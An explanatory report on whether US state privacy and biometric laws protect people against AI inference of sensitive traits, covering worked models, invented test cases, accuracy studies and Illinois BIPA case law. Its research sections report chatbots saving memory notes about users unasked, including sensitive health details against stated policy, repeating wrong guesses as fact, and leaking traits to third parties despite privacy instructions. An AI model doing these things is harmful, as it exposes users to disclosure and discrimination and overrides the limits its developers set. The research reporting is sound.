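# Do state privacy laws protect against AI inference of sensitive traits?

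## Inferred traits and the state laws that might cover them

An inferred trait is a characteristic that a company derives about a person from other data, instead of being told it or recording it directly. AI systems can estimate someone's health, religion, sexual orientation, age or mood from shopping records, camera images or everyday messages that state none of these things. Companies use these estimates to pick advertisements, send offers and adjust what a service shows. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so regulation in the United States falls mostly to the states, which have written several kinds of statute, few of them drafted mainly with inferred traits in mind.

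### Provided, observed and inferred data

A company can get information about a person in three ways. The person can provide it, for example by typing a birth date into a form. The company can observe it, for example by logging a purchase, a location or the time someone spent on a page. Or the company can infer it, by computing something that the person never stated and the company never observed.

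A pregnancy can become known by any of these routes. A woman may tell a shop she is pregnant when she sets up a baby registry, a clinic may detect the pregnancy with a blood test, and a retailer may guess it from her groceries. She knows about the registry and the blood test but probably not about the guess, so she has no chance to object to it or correct it. The retailer may also wrongly guess that a woman is pregnant.

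The line between observing and inferring is not sharp. A pharmacy that records an insulin sale has observed a purchase, but almost anyone reading that record would conclude that someone in the household has diabetes. Machine learning makes it possible to reach such conclusions from records that would mean nothing to a human reader, such as a switch to a different brand of hand lotion.

### How a model turns data into an estimate

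Suppose a retailer wants to know which of its customers are pregnant. It starts with customers it already knows are pregnant, perhaps from its baby registry, and a comparison group. For each customer, it records a 1 or a 0 for each of hundreds of products, such as unscented lotion, to show whether she bought it recently. A training program then searches for a weight for each product, so that the weights of the products a customer bought add up to a high total if she is known to be pregnant and a low total if she is in the comparison group.

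In one of the simplest models, logistic regression, the total for a new customer is

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a purchase, each w is the weight of that product and b is a baseline. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, a baseline of −3.9 gives a customer who bought none of the listed products a probability of about 2 percent. If lotion adds 1.4, a mineral supplement 1.6, cotton wool 0.9 and a large tote bag 0.6, a customer who bought all four has a total of 0.6 and a probability of about 65 percent. The retailer picks a cutoff, say 50 percent, and the software writes "likely pregnant" on her account.

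The input is the customer's purchases, none of which mention pregnancy, and the output is the probability and the label. The label leaves out the uncertainty shown by the probability. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 35 of every 100 customers who score 65 percent are not pregnant, yet all 100 get the same label.

Other systems work in a similar way but have different inputs and outputs. A camera that detects mood starts from measurements of a face and gives each possible mood a probability, such as 70 percent happy, 20 percent neutral and 10 percent annoyed. A chatbot starts from text and may state its guess in words, without a number. In each case, a law may cover the input but not the output, or the reverse.

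### Identifying and classifying

Identification establishes who someone is, while classification assigns a trait, such as age or mood, without establishing who the person is. A face recognition system identifies people by converting a face into a string of numbers, comparing it with stored strings from known people, and returning a name or an account. An age estimation system also converts the face into numbers, but it needs no stored faces because it passes the numbers to a model that returns an estimate, such as "about 34". A shopper could not tell which system was running by looking at the camera.

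Much biometric legislation grew out of worry about identification. In the opening findings of the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008), Illinois legislators reasoned that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. This concern about identity theft has little to do with a guess that a shopper looks bored. Texas legislators later amended their own biometric statute to distinguish identification from other uses of AI. Biometric Update's *Texas and Colorado take diverging paths on biometric privacy* reports that the amendment lets developers train AI models on biometric identifiers without meeting the statute's requirements, unless someone deploys the resulting system to uniquely identify individuals.

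A company can also classify a person it has already identified by other means. The retailer knows the customer's name from her loyalty account, so its model does not have to identify her.

### Three kinds of state law

Federal privacy statutes cover particular sectors. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), for example, binds health care providers, insurers and firms that handle records for them, but not a shop that guesses at a customer's health. Bills for a general law failed in 2022 and 2024. In April 2026 Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced another, the SECURE Data Act, and at its June hearing the parties split over whether a national standard should displace stronger state laws. In September Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, quoted Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP, who called the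 chance of passage by the end of the year "vanishingly small". On November 20 the law firm Wiley, in *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, still advised companies to prepare for a growing set of state laws.

Biometric laws are the oldest of these, starting with Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which took effect on October 3, 2008. It requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, or scans of hand or face geometry. Texas came next, then Washington in 2017. Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026) notes that the Texas and Washington statutes also require consent but leave enforcement to the state attorney general, whereas Illinois lets individuals sue, which is why most biometric litigation happens there. Other states have added biometric rules to broader statutes, as Colorado did in 2024.

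Comprehensive privacy laws cover personal data across most industries. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, counts nineteen states that enacted one between June 2018 and June 2024. California came first, with the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which voters strengthened in 2020. The other eighteen states based their laws on the Washington Privacy Act, a bill introduced in Washington State in 2019 and in later years. It never passed there, largely because legislators could not agree on whether individuals should be able to sue. Virginia adopted a version of it, and the rest followed with variations. Francis estimates that the CCPA covered about 39 million people and the other laws about 108 million, together nearly half of all Americans.

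No state enacted a comprehensive privacy law in 2025, but four did in 2026: Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a November summary from a technology trade association that would prefer a single federal law, puts the total at 23. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, counts 24 because it includes Florida, whose law mostly applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that also meet a further test, such as running a very large app store.

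The total also overstates the protection people have today, because only nineteen of the 23 laws are in force as of early December 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), the Louisiana and Oklahoma laws take effect on January 1, 2027, Alabama's on May 1, 2027, and Vermont's on January 1, 2028. Massachusetts may be the next state to enact a law. Its House passed a data privacy bill 146 to 0 in June, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026).

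Consumer health data laws, the newest kind, protect health information held by companies outside HIPAA, such as apps, shops and websites. Washington enacted the My Health My Data Act on April 27, 2023. It took effect on March 31, 2024 for most companies and June 30, 2024 for small businesses, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Health Comparison Chart NY WA CT* (2025). Nevada passed a similar law the same year, while Connecticut added health provisions to its comprehensive law. Vermont's new law also has health provisions, which apply to anyone who does business in the state, however small. Epstein Becker Green reports that New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill in January 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. Legislators took the bill up again in 2026.

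States have different combinations of these laws. Illinois has the most feared biometric statute, BIPA, and Washington has the model health data statute, but neither has a comprehensive privacy law. A Chicago resident has strong rights over a scan of her face, but few rights under state privacy statutes over a profile a shop builds from her receipts. A Denver resident has stronger rights over that kind of profile and also has biometric rights, but she has no statute like BIPA that lets her sue on her own behalf.

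### Four questions to put to each statute

Whether any one of these laws protects a person against an inferred trait depends on four things.

1. Is the estimate covered data? A statute applies only to the data in its definition. Most comprehensive laws cover information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person, and few mention estimates. Oregon's is an exception, as Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Comparison of US State Privacy Laws* (2025) points out, because its definition includes "derived data".

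2. Is it sensitive data? Comprehensive laws attach stricter rules to listed categories, such as religion, sexual orientation and, in most states, health. The hard part is whether a guess at a listed trait belongs on the list with the trait itself. Delaware has amended its law to include certain inferences from January 1, 2027. BIPA has no such upper tier, since everything it covers gets its full protection.

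3. What duty follows? For sensitive data, most comprehensive laws require the company to obtain consent first. Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of “Sensitive Data” Across US State Privacy Laws*, describe weaker versions: Utah and Iowa require only notice and a chance to opt out, and California gives people a right to limit certain uses. Other duties, such as showing people their data or deleting it on request, can apply to data that is not sensitive.

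4. Who can enforce the duty? Under BIPA, any "person aggrieved" can sue. Under the four comprehensive laws of 2026, only the state attorney general can, and must first give the company time to fix the problem. In California the attorney general shares the work with a dedicated privacy agency.

If the answer to the first question is no, the inquiry under that statute ends, though another statute may still apply to the same estimate. If the answer to the second is no, some duties usually remain. The fourth question matters more than its place in the list suggests, because a person whose only recourse is to complain to a busy attorney general may get nothing from even a broad right.

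### Three test cases

The following cases are invented, but each uses techniques of the kind described above.

In Case A, a clothing store in Chicago has a camera above its entrance. When a shopper looks toward it, software finds the face, measures its geometry and estimates the shopper's age, sex and mood. The software deletes the scan (the input) within a second. It never compares a face with stored faces, and the store does not learn anyone's name. The store keeps a log of the time of each visit and the three estimates (the output), and uses it to decide what to show on a screen by the door. It has not asked shoppers for permission.

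Case B is a pregnancy score. A retailer with customers in every state runs a loyalty program that stores each member's name, email address and purchase history. Every week, the retailer's model scores each account from 0 to 1 on how likely its owner is to be pregnant. The model uses only purchases of ordinary goods such as lotion, supplements and bags. It does not use pregnancy tests or maternity clothes, whose sale might count as health information even without a model. No customer has told the retailer that she is pregnant. The retailer stores the score on the account and sends coupons for baby products to customers who score above a cutoff.

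Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, explains that the comprehensive laws apply to companies outside the state if they do business there or collect data about its residents. The retailer may therefore owe different duties to a customer in Seattle and a customer in Chicago, even if their baskets and scores are identical.

In Case C, a chatbot service keeps notes about each user to tailor later conversations. Over several weeks, one user asks for recipes, travel ideas and help with a difficult email to a landlord, and never mentions a partner or his sexual orientation. The system nonetheless adds a note to his profile that he is probably gay. The note is stored in an account under his email address, with no probability attached. The company does not sell it or show it to him, but the chatbot uses it when he asks for suggestions. He provided every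 message himself, but he would not recognize the claim in the note, which may be false, as something he provided.

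## What AI systems can infer about people, and how often they are right

The chatbot in Case C labeled a user "probably gay" and had no way to check. Researchers can check such guesses by giving a model data from people whose traits they already know and counting how often it is right. That count means little by itself, so a useful study also gives a baseline, such as the score of an older method, human judges, or always guessing the most common answer. For example, if 80 percent of a sample are men, a program that always answers "man" scores 80 percent.

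### Text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that general-purpose language models can profile writers without special training. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine models for each writer's age, sex, location, income and four other attributes. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time overall, ranging from 97.8 percent for sex to 62.5 percent for income. In one example, a writer complains of getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver. With every explicit place name removed, GPT-4 still got location right 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent.

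The researchers, however, labeled the profiles themselves, based on what they could tell from reading them. They did not ask the writers, and they tested the models only on labels they were quite certain of. The 85.5 percent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, in forums chosen because people reveal personal details there.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each user's age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users stated any of these traits, then had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, guess the traits from the remaining messages. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. The score for each group combines the share of the model's guesses for that group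 that are right with the share of the group's members it finds, and the average across groups gives larger groups more weight.

| Trait | Llama 3.3 | Conventional trained model | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The language model was far better at inferring country, but it barely beat the conventional model on age. The averages also don't show who was mislabeled. Llama classified 165 of the 360 women as men, recognized only about half of the Pakistani users, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Its written explanations relied on stereotypes, treating technical topics as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American and contemporary interests as young. Newer models may do better, since Llama 3.3 dates from 2024.

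### Faces

The most disputed work on faces concerns sexual orientation. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a classifier on photographs of white Americans, mostly from dating profiles. According to *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), when the classifier was shown one gay man and one straight man, it gave the gay man the higher score 81 percent of the time (an "area under the curve" of 0.81). The figure for women was 71 percent. Human judges scored 61 percent for men and 54 percent for women.

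Wang and Kosinski took the result as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and the shape of the face. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that the classifier could be detecting glasses, makeup, facial hair or camera angle, since a phone held low makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. They found that answers to eight yes-or-no questions about grooming and lifestyle predicted women's orientation with an area under the curve of 0.70, about the same as the classifier achieved from a photograph.

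Leuner tested some of these explanations on 20,910 new dating photographs, without restricting race or country. The main model was 68 percent accurate for men and 77 percent for women. Head angle did not correlate with sexual orientation, and the models still worked after Leuner controlled for facial hair and eyewear. But a model given only heavily blurred pictures, which keep little except the main colors of the face and background, was still 63 percent accurate for men and 72 percent for women. Much of the signal may therefore come from how people present themselves in a dating profile. These experiments did not measure how accurate the classifiers would be on the shoppers in Case A, who walked past a camera and did not choose a photograph to attract a partner.

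Some current commercial models decline to guess a person's sexual orientation from a face. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) showed a Google model and an OpenAI model 150 computer-generated faces, and both consistently refused to say whether the person was gay or straight. When the researchers asked for versions edited to "look gay" or "look straight", Google's model almost always complied and OpenAI's did so about 70 to 83 percent of the time. Image classifiers could then tell the two kinds of picture apart with 83 to 88 percent accuracy, against 50 percent by chance. Because the faces are not of real people, this measures how consistent the models' stereotypes are, not whether the models could recognize a gay person. It does suggest that the refusals come from safety training, which another developer could leave out.

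*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced thousands of annotated photographs for testing how well a system can infer a person's health conditions or psychological traits by combining many pictures instead of using a single portrait.

### Voices

An audio model receives the sound of a voice as well as the words, so it can use accent, pitch and tone. According to *The Model Hears You* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o could infer a speaker's identity, gender and emotional state, even though OpenAI had trained it to refuse. *AudioTrust* (2025) tested several audio models with questions about speakers' age and ethnicity, and most revealed this information more than 80 percent of the time, sometimes using cues such as accent. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) extends this testing to eight sensitive attributes.

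*The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) has a weakness in its test recordings, some of which come from recent television dramas. Casting directors choose actors who sound right for a part, so a character's traits may be easier for a model to infer than those of a stranger on the telephone.

### Likes, searches and advertisements

In 2013 Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted private traits from the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. Work of that kind required a model trained on a large set of people whose traits were known. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) made such predictions without training a model. They asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe each of 891 Australian volunteers using only the ads Facebook had shown them, 435,314 in total.

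Gemini inferred gender correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guesses based on census proportions. It chose the right one of seven age brackets 41 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for always guessing the most common bracket. It got party preference right 40 percent of the time, against a baseline of 20 percent. It got income right 9 percent of the time, the same as always guessing the most common bracket. In a smaller test on 100 browsing sessions, six human judges averaged 74 percent on gender and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76 percent.

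These figures may not hold for other kinds of data or for the country as a whole. Facebook selects ads using its own estimates of who will respond, so Gemini's inferences relied partly on those estimates, which a list of groceries would not contain. The volunteers were also unrepresentative of the country. Always guessing the nationally most common party was right for only 3 percent of them.

Zaman and Garimella ran a similar comparison on 212 of their Indian participants, who also donated their Google and YouTube histories. Gender predictions from Google searches scored 0.90, but 174 of the 212 participants were men, and always answering "man" would have scored about 0.74. Religion predictions scored 0.83 from YouTube searches and 0.71 from ChatGPT conversations. About 80 percent of Indians are Hindu. If the sample resembled the country, always answering "Hindu" would also have scored 0.71,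 so the YouTube searches improved on that guess but the conversations did not.

None of these studies predicted pregnancy from purchases, so they give no accuracy figure for Case B.

### Chatbot memory

Some chatbots, like the one in Case C, keep notes between conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had made 96 percent of them without a detectable request from the user. About 7 percent contained information in the categories that European law protects most strictly, usually health, although OpenAI's policy is that the system should not save sensitive details unless asked. The 7 percent figure is rough because a language model sorted the notes, and it agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time. The researchers judged 84 percent of the notes to be directly grounded in what the user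 had said.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, found much more invention. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 made-up users, then asked for six pieces of writing, including a dating profile and a description of the user's apartment. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of the claims about the user went further than the three facts could support. A claim counted as unsupported even if it matched the made-up user's full profile, so these figures are not error rates. The task probably explains the difference from the ChatGPT notes. Three facts are not enough to describe a stranger's apartment, and that request produced the highest share of unsupported claims, at 59 percent.

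Once an AI assistant records a wrong guess about a user in its notes, the guess tends to stay there. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, each based on a real census record, who talked with an assistant over 80 sessions. When the assistant could consult its notes, it repeated earlier values in new replies, often treating them as fact. The simulated users often didn't correct the wrong ones, and the system recorded them again. When users refused to discuss a subject, the assistant's next guess moved toward the more sensitive answer, such as having no health insurance. Its guesses therefore became more accurate for users without insurance and less accurate for those who had it.

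An AI assistant can also reveal a trait to outsiders without naming it. For example, if its notes show that a user has diabetes and it books a hotel for a work trip, a request for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast may be enough for the travel coordinator to guess. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 950 such situations, with invented users and a second model playing the recipient. Even under instructions to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash left enough clues for the recipient to name the trait within three guesses in 16 to 25 percent of cases. These figures are net of the rate at which the recipient guessed the trait when the notes contained no sign of it. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies gave the trait away, so the rate for a single message would be lower.

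### Why test scores may not carry over

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from tests on invented users. This protects real people's privacy and lets researchers change one trait at a time, but a language model often wrote the data that another language model then interprets. If both associate a trait with the same clues, the second model will look more accurate than it would on real people, who fit those associations less neatly. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports 76.5 percent accuracy on the first guess for 2,166 attributes inferred from 240 synthetic conversations. It also finds that some attributes came up significantly more often in those conversations than in HOPE, an existing collection of counseling dialogues, and others significantly less often.

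Some traits also have no reliable record of the right answer. Case A's camera, for example, estimates mood. Developers usually train such a system on photographs that people have labeled happy or annoyed, so it learns which faces people call annoyed. It can match those labels perfectly and still mistake a shopper who frowns while reading small print for an annoyed one. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) calls this kind of shortcut "conceptual overfitting", meaning that developers force a complicated human trait to fit whatever data they have. The paper uses this idea to argue that people overstate what AI can infer.

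### The base rate

Even an accurate model will be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait is rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 customers of the retailer in Case B are pregnant, and that its model has 90 percent sensitivity (it flags 90 percent of pregnant customers) and 90 percent specificity (it correctly leaves 90 percent of the others unflagged). For every 1,000 customers, the model flags 18 of the 20 who are pregnant and 98 of the 980 who are not. Of the 116 customers who get baby coupons, 18, or about 16 percent, are pregnant.

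In general, if p is the share of people with the trait, the share of flags that are correct is

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If 2 percent of a shop's 1,000 customers have a trait, a model that correctly classifies 90 percent of people with the trait and 90 percent of people without it would produce 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so about 16 percent of its flags would be correct. If half the customers had the trait, about 90 percent of the same model's flags would be correct. A study that tests a model on equal numbers of people with and without a trait can therefore make it look much more reliable than it would be in a shop. At 2 percent, raising specificity, the share of people without the trait who are correctly classified, to 99 percent would cut the false flags from 98 to about 10 and make roughly 65 percent of flags correct. Overall accuracy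 is misleading here because the original model is right about 900 of the 1,000 customers, while a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 980.

The same problem can affect a model's probabilities. The example in the first section assumed these were accurate and gave a customer a 65 percent chance of being pregnant. If the retailer had trained the model on equal numbers of pregnant and other customers, but only 2 percent of its customers were pregnant, a score of 65 percent would correspond to a true chance of about 4 percent. The retailer can correct for this only if it knows how common pregnancy is among its customers.

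Andrew Gelman and colleagues pointed out that because gay people are a minority, a classifier that infers sexual orientation from faces would need to be very accurate to be useful on the general population. People also neglect base rates when they judge faces. Leuner cites a 2010 study by Christopher Olivola and Alexander Todorov in which people assumed that 90 percent of the population was heterosexual, but guessed "heterosexual" for only 60 percent of the photographs they saw.

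The retailer still has little reason to stop, because a flagged customer is almost eight times as likely to be pregnant as a customer picked at random, and a wasted coupon costs very little. Any other harm falls on the 98 customers whose accounts are falsely labeled.

### Harm from right and wrong guesses

A correct guess can reveal something a person has chosen to keep private. A retailer that infers a customer is pregnant may send baby coupons to a home she shares with a parent or partner she has not told. Revealing a person's sexual orientation can be much more dangerous. Datta and colleagues note that 66 countries criminalize same-sex activity and that six UN member states punish it with death.

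A wrong guess can have the same consequences, because a suspicious relative or a hostile official does not know that it is wrong. It can also deny people opportunities. Zaman and Garimella warn that advertisers could use inferred traits to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. In their data, the errors fell most heavily on people who did not fit the model's stereotypes, such as women who ask technical questions. To correct the chatbot's false note in Case C, the user has to discuss his sexual orientation with it, and a statute may or may not treat that note as sensitive data.

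Todorov called the implications of AI "face reading" "morally abhorrent" and argued that talk of the possibility might encourage repressive governments to try the algorithms even if they do not work.

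## Biometric identifiers in Illinois: whether a scan must be able to identify someone

An Illinois shopper who objects to the camera in Case A does not have to prove that its guess about her mood was wrong or harmed her. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that a violation of BIPA is by itself enough for a person to sue, according to *Getting BIPA Right*, a 2024 article by the law firm Morrison Foerster that argues for a narrow reading of the statute. She must still show that the store collected a kind of data the statute covers.

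### The definition and the consent rule

BIPA protects biometric identifiers and biometric information. A biometric identifier is a fingerprint, a voiceprint, a scan of the retina or iris, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". Biometric information is any information that is based on a biometric identifier and "used to identify an individual".

The Illinois General Assembly also listed things that are not biometric identifiers, including photographs, demographic data, and physical descriptions such as height or eye color. The statute therefore probably doesn't cover the picture Case A's camera takes, so a claim has to rest on the measurements the software makes from it. Courts have allowed such claims. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a woman alleged that Google had found her face in photographs and mapped its contours into a template, and the judge let the suit proceed.

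BIPA requires a company to give a person written notice and get a written release before it may "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" their biometric identifiers or biometric information. The notice must state the company's specific purpose and how long it will keep and use the data. An electronic signature has been enough for the release since August 2024. Even with a release, the company may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it.

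The statute's definition of a biometric identifier does not mention identifying anyone. Case A's software measures the geometry of a face, which appears to be a scan of face geometry. If such a scan is enough, the store needs a signed release from everyone who looks up at its camera. The store's lawyers would argue that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, and that the software uses these measurements only to guess age, sex and mood.

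### Facebook's face signatures

The most influential ruling on what a biometric identifier is comes from *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where Meta has its headquarters. Clayton Zellmer has never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him, which Facebook's software analyzed. He sued the company, now called Meta, for collecting his biometric identifiers without consent.

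The photographs went through Tag Suggestions, a feature Facebook launched in 2010 to suggest names for the people in a user's pictures. It worked in four stages.

1. Detection: the software looked for human faces in the photograph and cropped an image of each one.
2. Alignment: it centered the face, turned it forward and scaled it to a standard size. If this failed, the process stopped.
3. Representation: it converted the aligned image into a "face signature", a string of numbers standing for that image.
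4. Classification: it compared the signature with stored "face templates" and then deleted the signature, whether or not it had found a match.

Facebook made templates only for its users, and it compared each signature only with the templates of people who had turned on face recognition and were connected to the uploader. It had no template of Zellmer, so no comparison could return his name. Gary McCoy, a product manager, declared that the numbers in a signature did not correspond to eyes, noses or the distances between them, and that nobody could reconstruct the face from them.

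The trial judge, James Donato, had ruled for Facebook in 2022 because the company could not get consent from every stranger in its users' pictures. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reason because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, and "person" includes strangers. It still ruled for Facebook, finding that a face signature cannot identify anyone and is therefore neither a biometric identifier nor biometric information.

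Zellmer offered three pieces of evidence that the signature could identify him. First, a setting called the "recognizable indicator" was on for his face, but the judges found that this showed only that the software had detected a face. Second, the software had recorded the face's coordinates within the photograph, which the judges thought showed only its size. Third, the signature could be used to predict a person's age and gender. The judges answered that knowing a person's gender rules out about half the population, which "fails to identify anyone", and that also knowing their age does not change this. The software had also got Zellmer's gender wrong.

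A rough calculation supports the judges. In a city of 2.7 million people, spread evenly over two sexes and 80 years of age, correctly guessing someone's sex and age would still leave about 17,000 candidates. The judges held only that the ability to estimate age does not prove the ability to identify someone, so a scan that could do both would still be a biometric identifier under BIPA.

### The argument for an identification requirement

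Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion for the court makes roughly this argument:

1. An identifier is something that identifies.
2. Every item on BIPA's list can identify a person.
3. A scan is therefore a biometric identifier only if it can identify a person.
4. A face signature cannot identify a person.
5. A face signature is therefore not a biometric identifier.

The dictionary meaning of "identifier" is undisputed, but there is disagreement over whether it matters, since legislators wrote their own definition and courts normally apply a definition as written. The Ninth Circuit relied on *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which a woman spread chemicals on things her husband's mistress would touch, to give her a rash. The chemicals fit the statutory definition of a chemical weapon, but the US Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of the phrase to hold that she had not used one.

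*Bond* helps most when a definition reaches much further than the term it defines, and a face scan is closer to a "biometric identifier" than a skin irritant is to a chemical weapon, even if the scan serves only to guess a mood. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the trial judge's worry about consequences by quoting *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), in which the Illinois Supreme Court said that courts must apply clear text even when the results are "harsh, unjust, absurd or unwise". A few pages later, however, the Ninth Circuit pointed to consequences itself, saying that a broader reading would force Meta to abandon services or risk "perpetual liability". Ferrero, in *Identifiable to Whom?*, a 2025 comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, also notes how sharply this part of *Zellmer* departs from *Cothron*.

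The claim that every listed item can identify a person has a different weakness. Fingerprints and irises are unique, and the judges reasoned that words in a list should have similar meanings. But if every scan of face geometry can identify someone, the requirement excludes nothing, and if some cannot, the claim is not true of the whole list. Ferrero avoids this problem by reading "scan of face geometry" to mean only a scan that can single out one person, which excludes cruder scans. Her reading leads to the same result as the Ninth Circuit's without relying on *Bond*, though it depends heavily on the word "geometry".

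The rest of the statute gives the court better support. Companies must protect biometric identifiers at least as carefully as they protect "other confidential and sensitive information". BIPA defines confidential and sensitive information as information that "can be used to uniquely identify" an individual or their account or property. The word "other" suggests that legislators thought biometric identifiers could also be used this way.

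Zellmer's main objection also relied on the text, which includes "used to identify an individual" in the definition of biometric information but not in the definition of a biometric identifier. Courts usually assume that legislators omit a phrase deliberately when they include it in a neighboring provision.

The Ninth Circuit replied that Zellmer had confused necessary conditions with sufficient ones. In its view, BIPA excludes photographs, which can identify a person but are not on the list, as well as scans of face geometry that are on the list but cannot identify anyone. This reading is coherent, but it assumes the point in dispute, because a definition that begins with "means" ordinarily gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. The reply works only if *Bond* or the surrounding text has already shown that the list leaves out a condition.

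The missing phrase is weaker evidence against the court's reading than it seems, though. The court read "identifier" to require only the ability to identify someone, while the phrase in the other definition refers to actual use. The two definitions can therefore differ, as legislators apparently intended, and both can still concern identification.

Four days before *Zellmer*, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *Martell v. X Corp.* on different grounds. The plaintiff had uploaded a photograph to X, which ran it through PhotoDNA, a program that turns each image into a code (a "hash") so that X can find copies of known images and detect nudity. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the judge found that the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that PhotoDNA scanned faces rather than whole pictures, and had not alleged that the code could identify anyone. The judge asked how a business could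 notify people and get their consent if its scan could not identify them.

In Case A, the store could get consent without learning anyone's name by putting a screen by the door and switching on the camera only for shoppers who tap to agree. Consent requires contact with the person. A shop has that contact with its customers, but Facebook had none with Zellmer. The judges in *Zellmer* also refused to let the difficulty of getting consent decide who was protected.

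BIPA's history does not settle whether a scan must be able to identify someone either. Legislators acted after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint and held their prints alongside their names, addresses and card numbers. Morrison Foerster infers that they meant to protect biometric data tied to known people. But legislators also wrote that the "full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known", which is a reason to write a law that covers more than cases like Pay By Touch.

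The final premise, that a face signature cannot identify anyone, depends on the evidence in each case. McCoy's declaration went largely unanswered, and the judges limited their conclusion to "the record before us". Facebook's system shows why the evidence might differ in another case. When the face in a picture belonged to a user with a template, the same kind of signature led to a name. Zellmer's signature failed to identify him at least partly because Facebook had nothing to compare it with. Similarly, a fingerprint found on a glass doesn't identify anyone until someone finds a matching print on file, yet a fingerprint is clearly a biometric identifier.

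### Being able to identify and actually identifying

Companies have also argued for a stricter test, under which BIPA applies only if they actually use a scan to identify someone. The 2017 ruling in *Rivera* has language that supports both sides, describing an identifier in one place as measurements that "can be used to identify a person" and in another as measurements "used to identify a person".

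In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a federal court in southern Illinois considered Apple's Photos app, which scanned the faces in a user's pictures and sorted them into an album where the user could add names. Apple argued that it did not use the scans to identify anybody. The judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the scans could be biometric identifiers if it was possible to use them to identify people. An appeals court later vacated the judgment on other grounds, but the Ninth Circuit called the reasoning "particularly persuasive" and adopted it. Meta won in *Zellmer* because it argued that it could not identify nonusers from their face signatures, whereas Apple had argued only that it did not identify people.

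Three years after *Hazlitt*, the same Illinois court decided *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*. The defendant Lytx supplied DriveCam, a system that films and analyzes truck drivers. It asked for dismissal because the driver who sued had not alleged that anyone used the data to identify him. Judge Rosenstengel refused. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, quotes her as explaining that BIPA exists so that people understand "how that information will be used" and "who will have access to it" before they hand over biometric data. On this view, people have as much reason to want notice of a scan that detects drowsiness as of one that identifies them.

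*Lewis* conflicts with *Zellmer* less than it seems to, because a driver who need not allege that a company used a scan to identify him might still have to allege that it could have. Other judges have gone further and held that the scan need not be able to identify anyone. In *Colombo v. YouTube* (2023), a suit over a tool that blurs faces in videos, Judge Donato rejected YouTube's argument that the plaintiff had to allege facts showing that its data could identify the people in them. He had ruled for Facebook a year earlier. Ferrero cites two 2024 rulings from northern Illinois, *Konow v. Brink's* and *Brown v. AS Beauty*, which also found no identification requirement in BIPA's definition of an identifier.

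Morrison Foerster objects that *Colombo* discourages face blurring, a tool that protects bystanders' privacy. The objection is persuasive when the scan serves the person scanned, but much less so for a camera that guesses shoppers' moods to sell them clothes.

### Whose ability counts

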